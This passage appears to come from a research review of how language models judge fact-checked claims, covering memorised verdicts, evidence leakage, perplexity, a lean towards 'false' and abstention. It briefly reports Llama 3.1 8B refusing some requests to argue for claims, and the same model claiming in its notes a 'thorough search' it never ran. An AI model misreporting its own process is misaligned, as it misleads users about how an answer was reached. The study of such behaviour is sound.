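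*VeriTaS* (2026) tests newer models on claims that include images and video, both from memory and with web search. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average squared error in both conditions, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and systems built for fact-checking. Nearly all the models did worst on video claims, and many leaned strongly towards calling a claim compromised. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a similar tendency to reject claims, which helped it on Pinocchio.

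*Althea* (2026) compares tools people might actually use. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave the right verdict on all ten fact-checked claims, while Perplexity and a plain Google search each missed two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that is right 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 tries. All three tools could also find published fact-checks.

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the company Lenz asked five frontier models to rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from True to False. It reports that the models disagreed on 63 percent of the claims. The study has no verdicts from professional fact-checkers to score against, but at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the five can't have averaged more than about 87 percent accuracy. Their average could be far lower, since models can also agree on a wrong answer.

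No published study seems to have tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 assign PolitiFact's six ratings from memory, as DeVerna and colleagues did with models from 2024 and early 2025. The best score on that test is still o1's 0.38. GPT-4.1 did much better than the small models on every dataset in the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, so today's models would very likely beat 0.38, though by an unknown margin.

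## How much of a right answer is a remembered verdict

A model that rates an old claim correctly may have worked out the answer from facts it knows, or it may be remembering a verdict it read in training. Anyone who wants to use models on new rumours needs to know which, because nobody has investigated a new rumour yet and the model has no verdict to remember.

A model's training text may include reporting that appeared after someone made a claim, or even the fact-check itself. A search engine or dataset can also give the model pages that appeared after the claim. For example, PolitiFact's article on Bill Gates and McDonald's fries could be in the training text of a model with a late-2024 cutoff, and an older model could find it with a search engine.

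Only some of what a model remembers about a claim is leakage. AVeriTeC includes the claim that the rapper Kanye West was running for president in the 2020 elections. A model might remember news reports about the campaign, which a fact-checker could also have read at the time, or it might remember a fact-check that rated the claim. Only the remembered fact-check is leakage, but both memories produce the same answer.

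### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tested the training route on the 2,795 AVeriTeC claims labeled supported or refuted. They used spaCy, a program that finds names, places and dates in text, to replace those details with placeholders. They dropped the 241 claims where it found nothing to replace, which left 2,554. They then asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, whether each claim was true or false, once with the original wording and once with the placeholders, giving it no evidence either time. They expected its answers to stay about the same if it was judging the claims by their content.

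| Measure | Original claims | Names hidden | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall of true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall of false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Hiding the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 3 points, but the model accepted far fewer of the true claims. Of the 2,554 claims, 819 are true and 1,735 are false. Qwen accepted about 345 of the true claims with the names visible and about 107 with them hidden, a loss of 238 right answers. Because it rejected more claims overall, it also got about 158 more of the false claims right. The net loss was about 80 answers, so the change in accuracy understates the effect of hiding the names.

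One of the true claims was "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19." Qwen gave it a probability of being true of 1.00, to two decimal places. After the replacement, the claim read "GPE_1 has developed a new vaccine to fight PERSON_1", where GPE is spaCy's code for a country, city or state, and the probability fell to 0.00. Lu and Setiawan present this as a case where the model relied on a widely reported outcome.

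The example is not very good, because spaCy mistook COVID-19 for a person. The masked sentence is therefore about a vaccine against somebody, which is reasonable to reject. The claim about Kanye West also went from 1.00 to 0.00. Its masked version makes sense, but it says an unnamed rapper is running for president of an unnamed country. Very few rappers do that, so "false" is a sensible guess without the name.

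### Did the models lose memories or information?

Hiding a name removes whatever the model remembers about the outcome, but it also removes information that an honest fact-checker would need. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict credit downgrades from financial texts. The predictions were significantly better from the original texts than from anonymised ones. The researchers concluded that the difference came from the loss of useful names and numbers rather than from hindsight.

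Lu and Setiawan acknowledge that masked claims are harder to judge, so they ran the same test on two other models to separate this effect from that of memory. Phi-4, a Microsoft model of similar size to Qwen, was also trained on text from 2020. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on text that ended in December 2017, before 97.5 percent of the claims. Since its training text doesn't include those outcomes, any drop in its performance should show how much harder masking made the claims.

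| Model | Accuracy, names visible | Recall of true claims, names visible | Recall of true claims, names hidden | Fall in confidence, true claims | Fall in confidence, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.710 | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.279 | 0.089 |
| Phi-4 | 0.717 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.686 | −0.087 | −0.096 |

Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the answer "True". Phi-4 behaved like Qwen, so the result is not a quirk of one model. GPT-2-XL went the other way and accepted more claims once the names were gone. Lu and Setiawan combine the Qwen and GPT-2-XL results in a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control's change from the change in the model under study:

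(0.421 − 0.131) − (0.394 − 0.686) = 0.290 + 0.292 = 0.582

The estimate is 0.582, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.533 to 0.630. About half of it comes from GPT-2-XL's drift towards "True", which the researchers say has nothing to do with the content of the claims, so 0.582 is not an estimate of how much Qwen remembered. They conclude only that recall of memorised outcomes explains most of Qwen's own drop of 0.291.

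GPT-2-XL is a weak control for that conclusion. With the names visible, it was right less often than a program that always answers "false". The reported figures imply that it accepted 39 percent of the true claims and about 29 percent of the false ones. It could barely tell them apart, so removing the names could not weaken that ability much. A better control would be a model as capable as Qwen whose training text stopped before 2020.

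Lu and Setiawan anticipate part of this objection. When a claim becomes vague, each model may default to one answer, "False" for Qwen and "True" for GPT-2-XL. That default should affect true and false claims equally, so they subtract the fall in confidence on false claims from the fall on true ones. The difference is 0.190 for Qwen, 0.175 for Phi-4 and 0.009 for GPT-2-XL. They take it as a sign of memorised outcomes.

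This check helps, but Qwen already rejected 85 percent of the false claims, so its confidence in them had little room to fall. The contrast is smaller in proportional terms: the share of true claims that Qwen accepted fell by about two thirds, from 42 to 13 percent, and the share of false claims it accepted fell by about three fifths, from 15 to 6 percent. Much of the collapse therefore looks like a general shift towards "False", along with a real loss of ability to tell the claims apart. ROC-AUC would have separated these effects, because it doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between true and false, but Lu and Setiawan do not report it.

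The check also can't distinguish hindsight from what a fact-checker would have known when the claims appeared. Qwen's training data included the news from 2018 to 2020 that was available at the time as well as later news, while GPT-2-XL's included neither. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen and Phi-4 recognise true claims largely by drawing on training text about the people and places involved, but it doesn't show how much of that text reported outcomes or verdicts.

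### A test on models that had certainly seen the answers

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the benchmark's claims about news events of November 2025, and the researchers checked them by hand. Models judge each claim as real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence supplied in the prompt. To look for memorisation, the researchers replaced real names with invented ones ("Trump" became "Wannetta") in both the claim and the evidence. The sentences still made sense, and the model still had the information it needed.

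They also trained three open models on the test questions and their labels, to get models they knew had memorised the answers. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-30B, with evidence up to three days after each event.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Trained on the answers | 99.9 percent | 84.8 percent |

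The model that had seen the answers lost 15 points when the names changed, and the ordinary one lost under 6. So changing names does expose memorised answers, which the GPT-2-XL results could not establish. But a drop of a few points is not a sign of memorisation, since the ordinary model had one too.

The contaminated model still scored 13 points above the ordinary one when both were tested with invented names, presumably because it recognised the rest of the wording. This suggests that hiding names can also understate how much a model remembers.

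Three rounds of training on the exact questions give a model much more exposure to them than reading a fact-check once among billions of pages. Fine distinctions may also be harder to memorise. *DCR* (2025), a study of contaminated benchmarks, used LIAR2, a newer six-label dataset related to LIAR. It found signs that Qwen2.5-7B had already seen related material, but not enough to solve the task. Even after the researchers deliberately exposed models to test data, the best reached only about 45 to 50 percent accuracy.

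### Can a model set its memories aside?

Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date, such as April 2020, is the simplest way to remove hindsight, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested such instructions, though not on fact-checked claims. With a basic instruction, Llama-3.3-70B answered 68 percent of factual questions as if it did not know about later events. When asked what would follow from a situation that later events had changed, it chose the answer that fit the earlier date only 39 percent of the time.

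Lu and Setiawan tried to remove hindsight from the model's internal state. They gave Qwen3-14B a claim with evidence, compressed its final hidden states, and trained a small classifier that could pass on only eight numbers, two numbers or one. To see how much hindsight remained in those numbers, they had a smaller model use the fact-checking article to write a neutral account of how each story turned out. They then measured how much better the numbers predicted that account than the evidence alone did.

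When the classifier's internal state had eight numbers, it explained an extra 17 percent of the variation in the accounts. This fell to 5 percent with two numbers and 3 percent with one. Macro F1 on AVeriTeC fell from 0.61 to 0.58 and then to 0.51 over the same reductions. Training the classifier with an explicit penalty for carrying outcome information worked less well than making it narrower.

These percentages probably overstate the hindsight, because the accounts partly gave away the verdict. The researchers had banned verdict words and negations, but 41 percent of the accounts contained some anyway (52 percent for refuted claims and 17 percent for supported ones). A classifier has to carry information about whether a claim is true, so some of the measured leakage is just that information.

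### Evidence that already contains the verdict

The evidence route is easier to inspect, because researchers can read what the model received. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined MultiFC, whose compilers had collected evidence for each claim with a Google search. For 11,267 of 16,244 false or misleading claims, or about 70 percent, they found at least one search result that came from a fact-checking site or contained phrases revealing the verdict.

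They then checked this by hand. Of 100 claims their search had flagged, 97 did have leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 claims it had not flagged. These figures suggest the true share of claims with leaked evidence is nearer 77 percent.

Removing the original fact-check doesn't remove its verdict, because other sites repeat it. One MultiFC claim is that the country singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group. The evidence for it included a Pinterest page with a sentence beginning "Fake news reports", which revealed the verdict even though Pinterest is not a fact-checking site.

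Glockner and colleagues also showed that a model will use leaked evidence. They trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's rating from the search results, with or without the claim itself. On claims with leaked evidence, it was right 59 percent of the time either way. On claims without leaked evidence, it was right 23 percent of the time from the search results alone and 26 percent with the claim added. The two groups of claims had different mixes of ratings, so the researchers also compared leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims, and the leaked evidence still helped.

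A system that predicts the rating without reading the claim is not checking it. The same concern applies to the summaries DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, because each ended with PolitiFact's verdict.

### Evidence published after the claim

A page that mentions no verdict can still report events that happened after the claim. AVeriTeC records when the Internet Archive saved each evidence page but not when the page first appeared, so Lu and Setiawan had to recover the publication dates. They looked in the web address, then in the page's metadata, and used the archive date only as a last resort. They found trustworthy dates for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 419 of those were dated after the claim.

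They then gave Qwen3-14B two sets of evidence, each with up to five pieces per claim. One set drew on everything in AVeriTeC except fact-checkers' own pages. The other included only evidence that they could show existed when someone made the claim. With no evidence, the model was right 75.3 percent of the time.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, only evidence shown to predate the claim | Accuracy, all evidence | Gain, in points |
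|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,361 | 74.6 percent | 83.5 percent | 9.0 |
| Some evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,152 | 82.4 percent | 85.5 percent | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2 percent | 84.4 percent | 6.3 |

Ignoring the dates therefore made the model look 6.3 points more accurate. Some of this gain is not hindsight, because the dated version left the model with no evidence for more than half the claims. For claims with evidence in both versions, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since their filter also removed older pages that they couldn't date.

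That limit is reasonable for the 1,152 claims it comes from, but less so for the whole set. Some of the evidence for the other 1,361 claims must also have appeared later, and a model that reads it has hindsight too. Too many dates are missing or unreliable to say how much. Of the evidence in the undated version, only 8 percent had a reliable date after the claim. Another 40 percent had only a later archive date, which doesn't show when the page first appeared, and 20 percent had no date. The safest reading is that later documents account for at most 6.3 points, and probably quite a bit less.

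The result was very different on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims involving numbers, where the two versions differed by 0.05 points. The model had almost no later documents to learn from there, so the small difference doesn't show that models are immune to hindsight on numerical claims. About 91 percent of the evidence in QuanTemp++ would have passed the date filter, and 70 percent of its claims had exactly the same evidence in both versions, compared with 19 percent on AVeriTeC. The size of the leak therefore depended mostly on how each dataset's creators collected evidence.

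Relying on memory can also hide the effect of evidence. When Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal state, its accuracy on AVeriTeC was about the same with either version of the evidence, apparently because it relied on memory and made little use of the evidence. After they removed some of the memorised information, later evidence seemed to help it more, although the differences were within the variation between training runs.

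### Why there is often nothing to find

It is not surprising that so many claims had no dated evidence from before they appeared, since false claims often fill a gap in reliable information. Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 100 false or misleading claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on evidence such as altered images or scam websites, and sorted the other 75 by the main strategy the fact-checkers had used.

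| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's own reasoning or source did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Reported that no trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

Only 20 of the 75 claims had the kind of counter-evidence that a FEVER claim has. One was that nobody had ever asked Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, about the coronavirus, and an interview transcript was enough to refute it. Another claim was that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, because making the vaccines requires a chemical from sharks. Nobody publishes an article saying that vaccine makers are not killing sharks, so the fact-checkers had to refute the claimant's reasoning, and their article became the counter-evidence.

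Some claims are harder to check than they look. One said that 90 percent of rural women in Morocco were illiterate. No comparable official statistic existed to settle it, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it came from a decade-old report.

A search that starts from the words of a claim can therefore miss the relevant evidence. Glockner and colleagues call the problem circular, because refuting a false claim requires knowing where it came from, and the wording often doesn't reveal that. Their sample is small and comes from two American organisations, but it suggests that a test with clean, dated evidence will be much harder than the tests on which most systems have scored well. It also shows why a model benefits so much from remembering the published fact-check, which for many claims may be the only direct refutation.

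### Claims from before and after the training cutoff

Another test for remembered verdicts is to compare a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff. If the model relies heavily on remembered verdicts, its accuracy should fall after the cutoff. Saju and colleagues made this comparison on their multilingual set of claims and found the opposite.

| Model | Training cutoff | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
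|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 66.1 percent | 79.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 72.6 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 63.3 percent | 68.6 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | about 55 percent | about 55 percent |

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that models recite fact-checks and fail without them. But it doesn't show that memory is unimportant, because the claims also changed. Glockner and colleagues counted the ratings of 20,274 PolitiFact claims and found that fact-checkers increasingly chose false claims after 2016. By 2021, fewer than 10 percent of the claims they checked were rated True or Mostly True. If other fact-checkers followed the same trend, a model that tends to reject claims would score higher on recent ones even if it knew nothing about them.

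Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of false claims and 40 percent of true ones. Its accuracy is 75 percent if 30 percent of the claims are true, and 85 percent if only 10 percent are. That ten-point rise is about as large as the gains of the two OpenAI models. It would be fairer to compare either macro F1 or separate accuracies for true and false claims.

Saju and colleagues offer other explanations. OpenAI may have added newer information to its models after the official cutoff, claims made after the cutoff may concern earlier events, and the models may also respond to how a claim sounds. To test the second explanation, the researchers collected 3,033 newer claims, dated August 2024 to February 2025, and had GPT-4o pick out those that required knowledge of events after the cutoff to check. Accuracy on these claims was almost the same as on the others. GPT-4o got 83.5 percent of them right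 and 81.7 percent of the others, and GPT-3.5 got 74.6 and 75.1 percent.

The GPT-4o figure covers only 917 of 1,970 such claims, because the model gave no verdict on the rest. It may have answered the ones that were easiest to guess. Even so, it could not have remembered the outcomes of events that came after its training, so it must have reached those answers some other way.

Other researchers have found the same thing. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after its training cutoff. The model classified 74.5 percent correctly, compared with 57 percent for always answering "real". The researchers checked that none of the 254 fake items appeared word for word in sources from before June 2024. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, also found that accuracy on claims from fact-checking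 sites stayed high after models' cutoffs. They suggest that such claims either resemble older material or share superficial patterns that give them away. When they had a model repeatedly rewrite real news into false versions designed to deceive, the ROC-AUC of a GPT-4o system with search fell 17.5 points.

The date of a claim is also a poor guide to what a model needs to know to check it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared fact-checking articles written by six models with professionals' articles on the same claims, from the last quarter of 2025. Some of the models' articles were suspiciously similar to the professionals', even though the professionals had published theirs after the models' cutoffs. The researchers examined four such claims and found that they concerned historical events, established policies or other facts that were already public. They call this contamination, but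 fact-checkers also use old facts to check new claims.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave a model 800 AI-generated false claims about events after its training cutoff and asked on what basis it could judge each one. The model reported no basis for 398 claims, general knowledge for 370, a familiar pattern for 31 and recall of a specific fact for one. A model's account of its own knowledge isn't reliable evidence, but the answers varied sensibly by topic. The model reported no basis for more than half the claims about the Paris Olympics or the Baltimore bridge collapse, but for only 17 percent of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, a favourite subject of older conspiracy theories.

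## Judging by plausibility, and declining to judge

A model that doesn't remember a claim's verdict can judge whether the claim sounds likely, work out the answer from related facts it does remember, fall back on a default answer such as "false", or decline to answer. A single score in a memory-only test mixes all of these.

### Plausibility measured as surprise

A language model gives every word a probability based on the words before it, so researchers can measure how likely a sentence is to a model without asking it a question. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities for the whole sentence. If a sentence has N words and p_i is the probability of word i, then

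perplexity = (1/p_1 × 1/p_2 × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the words were, on average, as surprising as a pick from ten equally likely options.

In *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020), Lee, Bang and colleagues proposed that false claims tend to have higher perplexity than true ones. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model that could not have read about COVID-19. For each claim about the disease, they retrieved three relevant sentences, from scientific papers or from the sources PolitiFact had quoted, and trained GPT-2 a little further on those sentences. After the words "5G communication transmits", the model gave "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002. They called a claim false if its perplexity was above a threshold, which they set between 15 and 24 using other claims from the same set.

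| Claim | Label | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight can kill the virus | False | 385.0 |
| 5G helps the virus spread | False | 178.2 |
| Extra vitamin C can prevent the disease | False | 42.0 |
| Not touching the eyes, nose and mouth helps prevent it | True | 26.5 |
| Antibiotics do not kill the virus | True | 17.2 |
| The disease spreads from person to person | True | 3.4 |

The method was right on 75 percent of 142 health claims, compared with 71 percent for a baseline that always answers "false". On 340 PolitiFact claims about the pandemic, it was right on 74 percent, below the baseline's 77 percent. But its macro F1 there was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the baseline, so the perplexity scores did carry some information.

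The retrieved sentences make this more than a test of memory. A year later, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, tested a similar method with and without evidence. This time they did no further training and put the evidence before the claim. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model, with a threshold chosen from 50 labelled examples.

| Claims | Always answering "unsupported" | Perplexity, no evidence | Perplexity, with evidence |
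|---|---|---|---|
| 172 health claims about COVID-19 | 58.7 percent | 73.4 percent | 78.2 percent |
| 340 PolitiFact claims about COVID-19 | 77.4 percent | 72.0 percent | 72.8 percent |
| 6,666 FEVER claims | 50.0 percent | 56.7 percent | 73.7 percent |

The health claims are good evidence that plausibility alone can help. GPT-2 had no information about the disease, yet it beat the baseline by almost 15 points. Some of that gain may come from style, since many of the true claims, unlike many of the myths, read like a health agency's leaflet. On the PolitiFact claims, even using the fact-checkers' written justifications as evidence barely raised the score.

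### Why the unusual is not the same as the false

Perplexity measures how unusual a sentence is, and a true sentence can be unusual for many reasons. The true claim about touching one's face was originally worded "Avoid touching eyes, nose and mouth help prevent COVID-19". Its perplexity of 26.5 is above every threshold used in the 2020 experiment, probably in part because the grammar is wrong. Another true claim, about a COVID-19 testing company's ties to the Kushner family, ended with a sarcastic aside and had an extremely high perplexity, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its odd sentence structure.

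Negated claims are harder to judge. For the 2021 paper, the researchers added an opposite to each health claim, so that "5G helps COVID-19 spread" appeared alongside a version saying it does not. With a threshold chosen from two examples, the smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent, which is close to guessing because half the claims in such a set are true. A claim and its negation share nearly all their words, and the model mostly responded to those shared words.

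Perplexity is also a weaker signal in longer sentences. Replacing "information" with "COVID-19" makes one word 3,500 times less likely. This multiplies the perplexity of a four-word sentence by 3,500^(1/4), or about 7.7, but that of a 20-word sentence by only about 1.5, which differences in style could easily hide. Viral claims are often long, and the error may be in a single number or date.

Perplexity would probably misjudge the claims about Bill Gates's potato farm and the McDonald's pesticide, just as common sense does. Repetition may make this worse, because a rumour that thousands of websites repeat becomes likely text. A similar measure did hold up well against INTRA on AVeriTeC, but perplexity is better suited to choosing which claims a person should check first than to giving verdicts.

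### Classifiers that read only the wording

A program can also learn what false claims tend to look like. As earlier sections described, small models given only a claim's text beat the majority baseline on both X-Fact and PolitiFact claims. Information about the speaker is another shortcut. On LIAR's six labels, a 2018 classifier that used speaker data and no evidence was right 46 percent of the time, according to Lee and colleagues, while one that used the fact-checkers' justifications was right 35 percent of the time. The 46 percent figure is inflated because LIAR's speaker data partly reveal the correct label.

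Such shortcuts can fail when the claims change. Lee and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on LIAR with both the justifications and the speaker data. It was right on 80 percent of the PolitiFact claims about COVID-19 but only 42 percent of the health claims, which have no speaker. Always answering "false" would have been right on 71 percent of the health claims.

Large chatbots may also judge claims by their wording, though the evidence is less direct. Saju and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort their 61,514 multilingual claims by whether they were stated as facts (40 percent) or as opinions (60 percent). All five models they tested judged the claims stated as facts less accurately.

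| Model | Accuracy, stated as fact | Accuracy, expressed as opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8 percent | 78.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2 percent | 77.1 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 percent | 66.6 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0 percent | 57.5 percent |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2 percent | 60.9 percent |

Many of the "opinions" are presumably checkable claims in emotional or subjective language, since fact-checkers generally avoid pure opinions. Saju and colleagues suggest that models do better on these because they rely on tone, formality and plausibility, which are better clues in a subjective claim, whereas judging a plain factual statement requires knowledge. The opinion claims may instead be more often false, which would favour models that lean towards answering "false". A regression on GPT-3.5's errors counts somewhat against this explanation, because the odds of an error were still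 2.7 times lower for opinions after controlling for the claims' age, language and label. It doesn't prove that tone is the cause.

GPT-3.5's errors also varied by subject and language. It was wrong on 37 percent of claims about the economy and environment and 22 percent of those about health. Its error rate was 50 percent in Serbian and 12.5 percent in Dutch. It did worse than chance on factual-sounding Serbian claims about the economy and environment from before 2019, with an error rate of 68 percent.

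### Leaning towards "no"

When a model can't settle a question from memory or from its wording, it may fall back on a default answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4o and three open models with seven sets of general-knowledge questions. They sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong, or lacked the knowledge. They then asked each question once for a "yes" or "no" and once as a choice between two full statements. If a model's errors came only from wrong knowledge, they should appear in both formats.

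The answer format mattered mostly when the model lacked the knowledge. In those cases, the lean towards the negative answer was stronger in the yes-or-no format for 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The lean was not tied to model size, since GPT-4o leaned more than the much smaller Mistral-7B. Step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. Reasoning consistently raised scores when the models chose between statements, but it brought small gains or losses when they answered "yes" or "no". This may be one reason why reasoning models gained little on average on PolitiFact claims, although those models chose from a scale of ratings.

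Pinocchio's questions are yes-or-no, and GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned towards "No" on its viral claims. Qwen and Phi-4 likewise accepted far fewer true claims when researchers hid the names. The lean persists in newer models. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, two versions of GPT-5.4 scored PolitiFact claims from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading) without web search.

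| PolitiFact rating | Claims | Average score, GPT-5.4 mini | Average score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Both models put the four ratings in the right order, but the smaller one gave True claims an average score of 0.66. The prompt probably contributed, because it lists six signs of misinformation and no signs of accuracy. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) found a similar effect. When asked to look for fallacies in health claims, models reported them in 85 to 99 percent of the misleading claims and 78 to 99 percent of the true ones.

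Safety training may add to the lean. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting or refuting 500 AVeriTeC claims. It refused at least once for 94 claims when asked to support them and for two when asked to refute them. One of the refused claims was "5G causes COVID-19". The passages were used only to guide a search for evidence, and the share of each final verdict changed by at most four percentage points.

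### Combining remembered facts

A model can avoid all these shortcuts if it knows the relevant facts and puts them together correctly. For example, AVeriTeC includes the claim that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud, and that "they stole from dying people". The annotators labeled it refuted because the company was sold in 2004 and the lawsuit dates from 2013.

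To get there from memory, a model has to do four things:

1. Recall that the company changed hands in 2004.
2. Recall that the lawsuit began in 2013.
3. Subtract one year from the other, which gives nine years.
4. Notice that the claim omits the sale, and judge that a reader who knew about it would come away with a different impression.

The last step is the hardest to define. A lawsuit can concern events from years earlier, so a thorough checker would also check which years this one covered. On PolitiFact's scale, the rating would be Half True, Mostly False or False, depending on how much the omission matters.

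Errors also accumulate over the steps. Suppose a model recalls each date 80 percent of the time, subtracts correctly 95 percent of the time and judges the omission correctly 70 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets through all four

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent of the time. Its score on the claim could be higher or lower than that. A model that knows nothing and answers "false" by default is marked correct. A model that remembers the settlement and the connection to Gaetz, but not the sale, is likely to accept the claim. So a little knowledge can do worse than none, and the final label doesn't show which steps succeeded.

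Bakke and Heggelund traced this claim through four versions of HerO, a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary fact-check, searches for documents that resemble it, and then gives a verdict. The versions differed only in whether the imaginary fact-check was to support the claim, refute it, be balanced, or follow the system's usual instructions. Two versions returned "refuted", one "conflicting evidence", and one "not enough evidence". Three of the four had the same top three pieces of evidence but gave three different verdicts, though evidence further down the list varied more. The researchers picked this claim because the verdicts differed, so it is not typical, but it suggests that finding the facts isn't the only difficulty.

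Other experiments support this. Open models got many HOVER claims wrong even when the prompt included the right sentences. In *Grounding Fallacies*, researchers gave models passages from scientific papers that did not really support the claims citing them. The models accepted more of the false claims than they had from memory, apparently because they did not notice the mismatch.

Language models seem particularly weak at detecting misleading omissions. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of an Indian-style headline, "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023", which leaves out that the government will provide the gadgets. Nothing in the headline is false, so only someone who knows the missing fact can see the problem. *RCMN* (2026) tested several families of models on misleading public messages, giving them the claim and some context. The models could often identify the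 reader's likely interpretation, the emotional tone and the intent, but they were considerably less reliable at identifying how a message misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or on evidence outside the message. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) uses other news coverage of the same subject to infer what an article left out, but a model working from memory has to supply that coverage itself.

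### Declining to judge

A model that can't work out an answer can say so, if the prompt allows it. Saju and colleagues asked models to answer "true", "false" or, if they could not reach a verdict, "no verdict". They counted Mostly True claims as true and partly false or misleading ones as false. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3 percent, but declined to judge 43 percent of the claims. These two figures add up to more than 100, so the accuracy must cover only the claims it answered. The last two columns below are based on the same reading for all five models.

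| Model | Declined | Accuracy on answered claims | Right, per 100 claims | Wrong, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0 percent | 73.3 percent | 42 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6 percent | 69.4 percent | 58 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4 percent | 63.8 percent | 57 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6 percent | 54.6 percent | 41 | 34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 percent | 53.4 percent | 34 | 30 |

GPT-4o made by far the fewest mistakes, but it also gave fewer right answers than GPT-3.5 or the smallest Llama. Mixtral declined to judge more than a third of the claims and was barely more accurate than chance on the rest, so its refusals did little to remove the claims it would get wrong.

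Bakke and Heggelund found a model that declined to judge even more often. They had Llama 3.1 8B write and answer three questions about each of the 500 AVeriTeC claims from memory, then label the claim. It labelled 235 claims "not enough evidence", 133 refuted, 99 supported and 33 conflicting. The full HerO system, which had evidence, used "not enough evidence" for only 12.

One of the 235 is the claim that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. In its notes, the model described "a thorough search" that found no credible source, although it had no search tool. It concluded that the claim might be an unsubstantiated rumour or false, but still labelled it "not enough evidence".

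This is the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that declined to judge only 10 percent of claims in Saju and colleagues' test. The two tests used different claims and different prompts. One prompt asked only for labels on batches of claims, while the other asked for questions and answers first and offered four labels. How often a model declines therefore depends partly on the test. Bakke and Heggelund also cite a study in which ChatGPT declined between 1 and 8 percent of claims.

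Giving models an "unanswerable" option reduces their lean towards "no". In experiments by Song and colleagues, models switched to that option more often from "no" than from "yes", especially when they lacked the knowledge to answer. But they also gave up some correct answers. In the yes-or-no format, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 60 percent of its correct "no" answers to questions it had shown it could answer, while GPT-4o abandoned only 7 percent.

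### Accuracy against coverage

Plain accuracy treats declining as a mistake, while accuracy on answered claims ignores it altogether. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, use three measures together:

- Coverage, which they call the certainty rate, is the share of all claims that get a definite verdict.
- Selective accuracy is the share of those definite verdicts that are right.
- Abstention-friendly accuracy is the share of all claims on which the model is either right or declines.

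None of these measures is enough alone. A model can reach 100 percent selective accuracy by answering one easy claim correctly and declining the rest, and 100 percent abstention-friendly accuracy by declining every claim.

Suppose a model rates 100 claims, sorts them into five groups of 20 from most to least confident, and gets 19, 17, 14, 11 and 9 right in those groups. The table shows how its results change as it answers more groups in that order.

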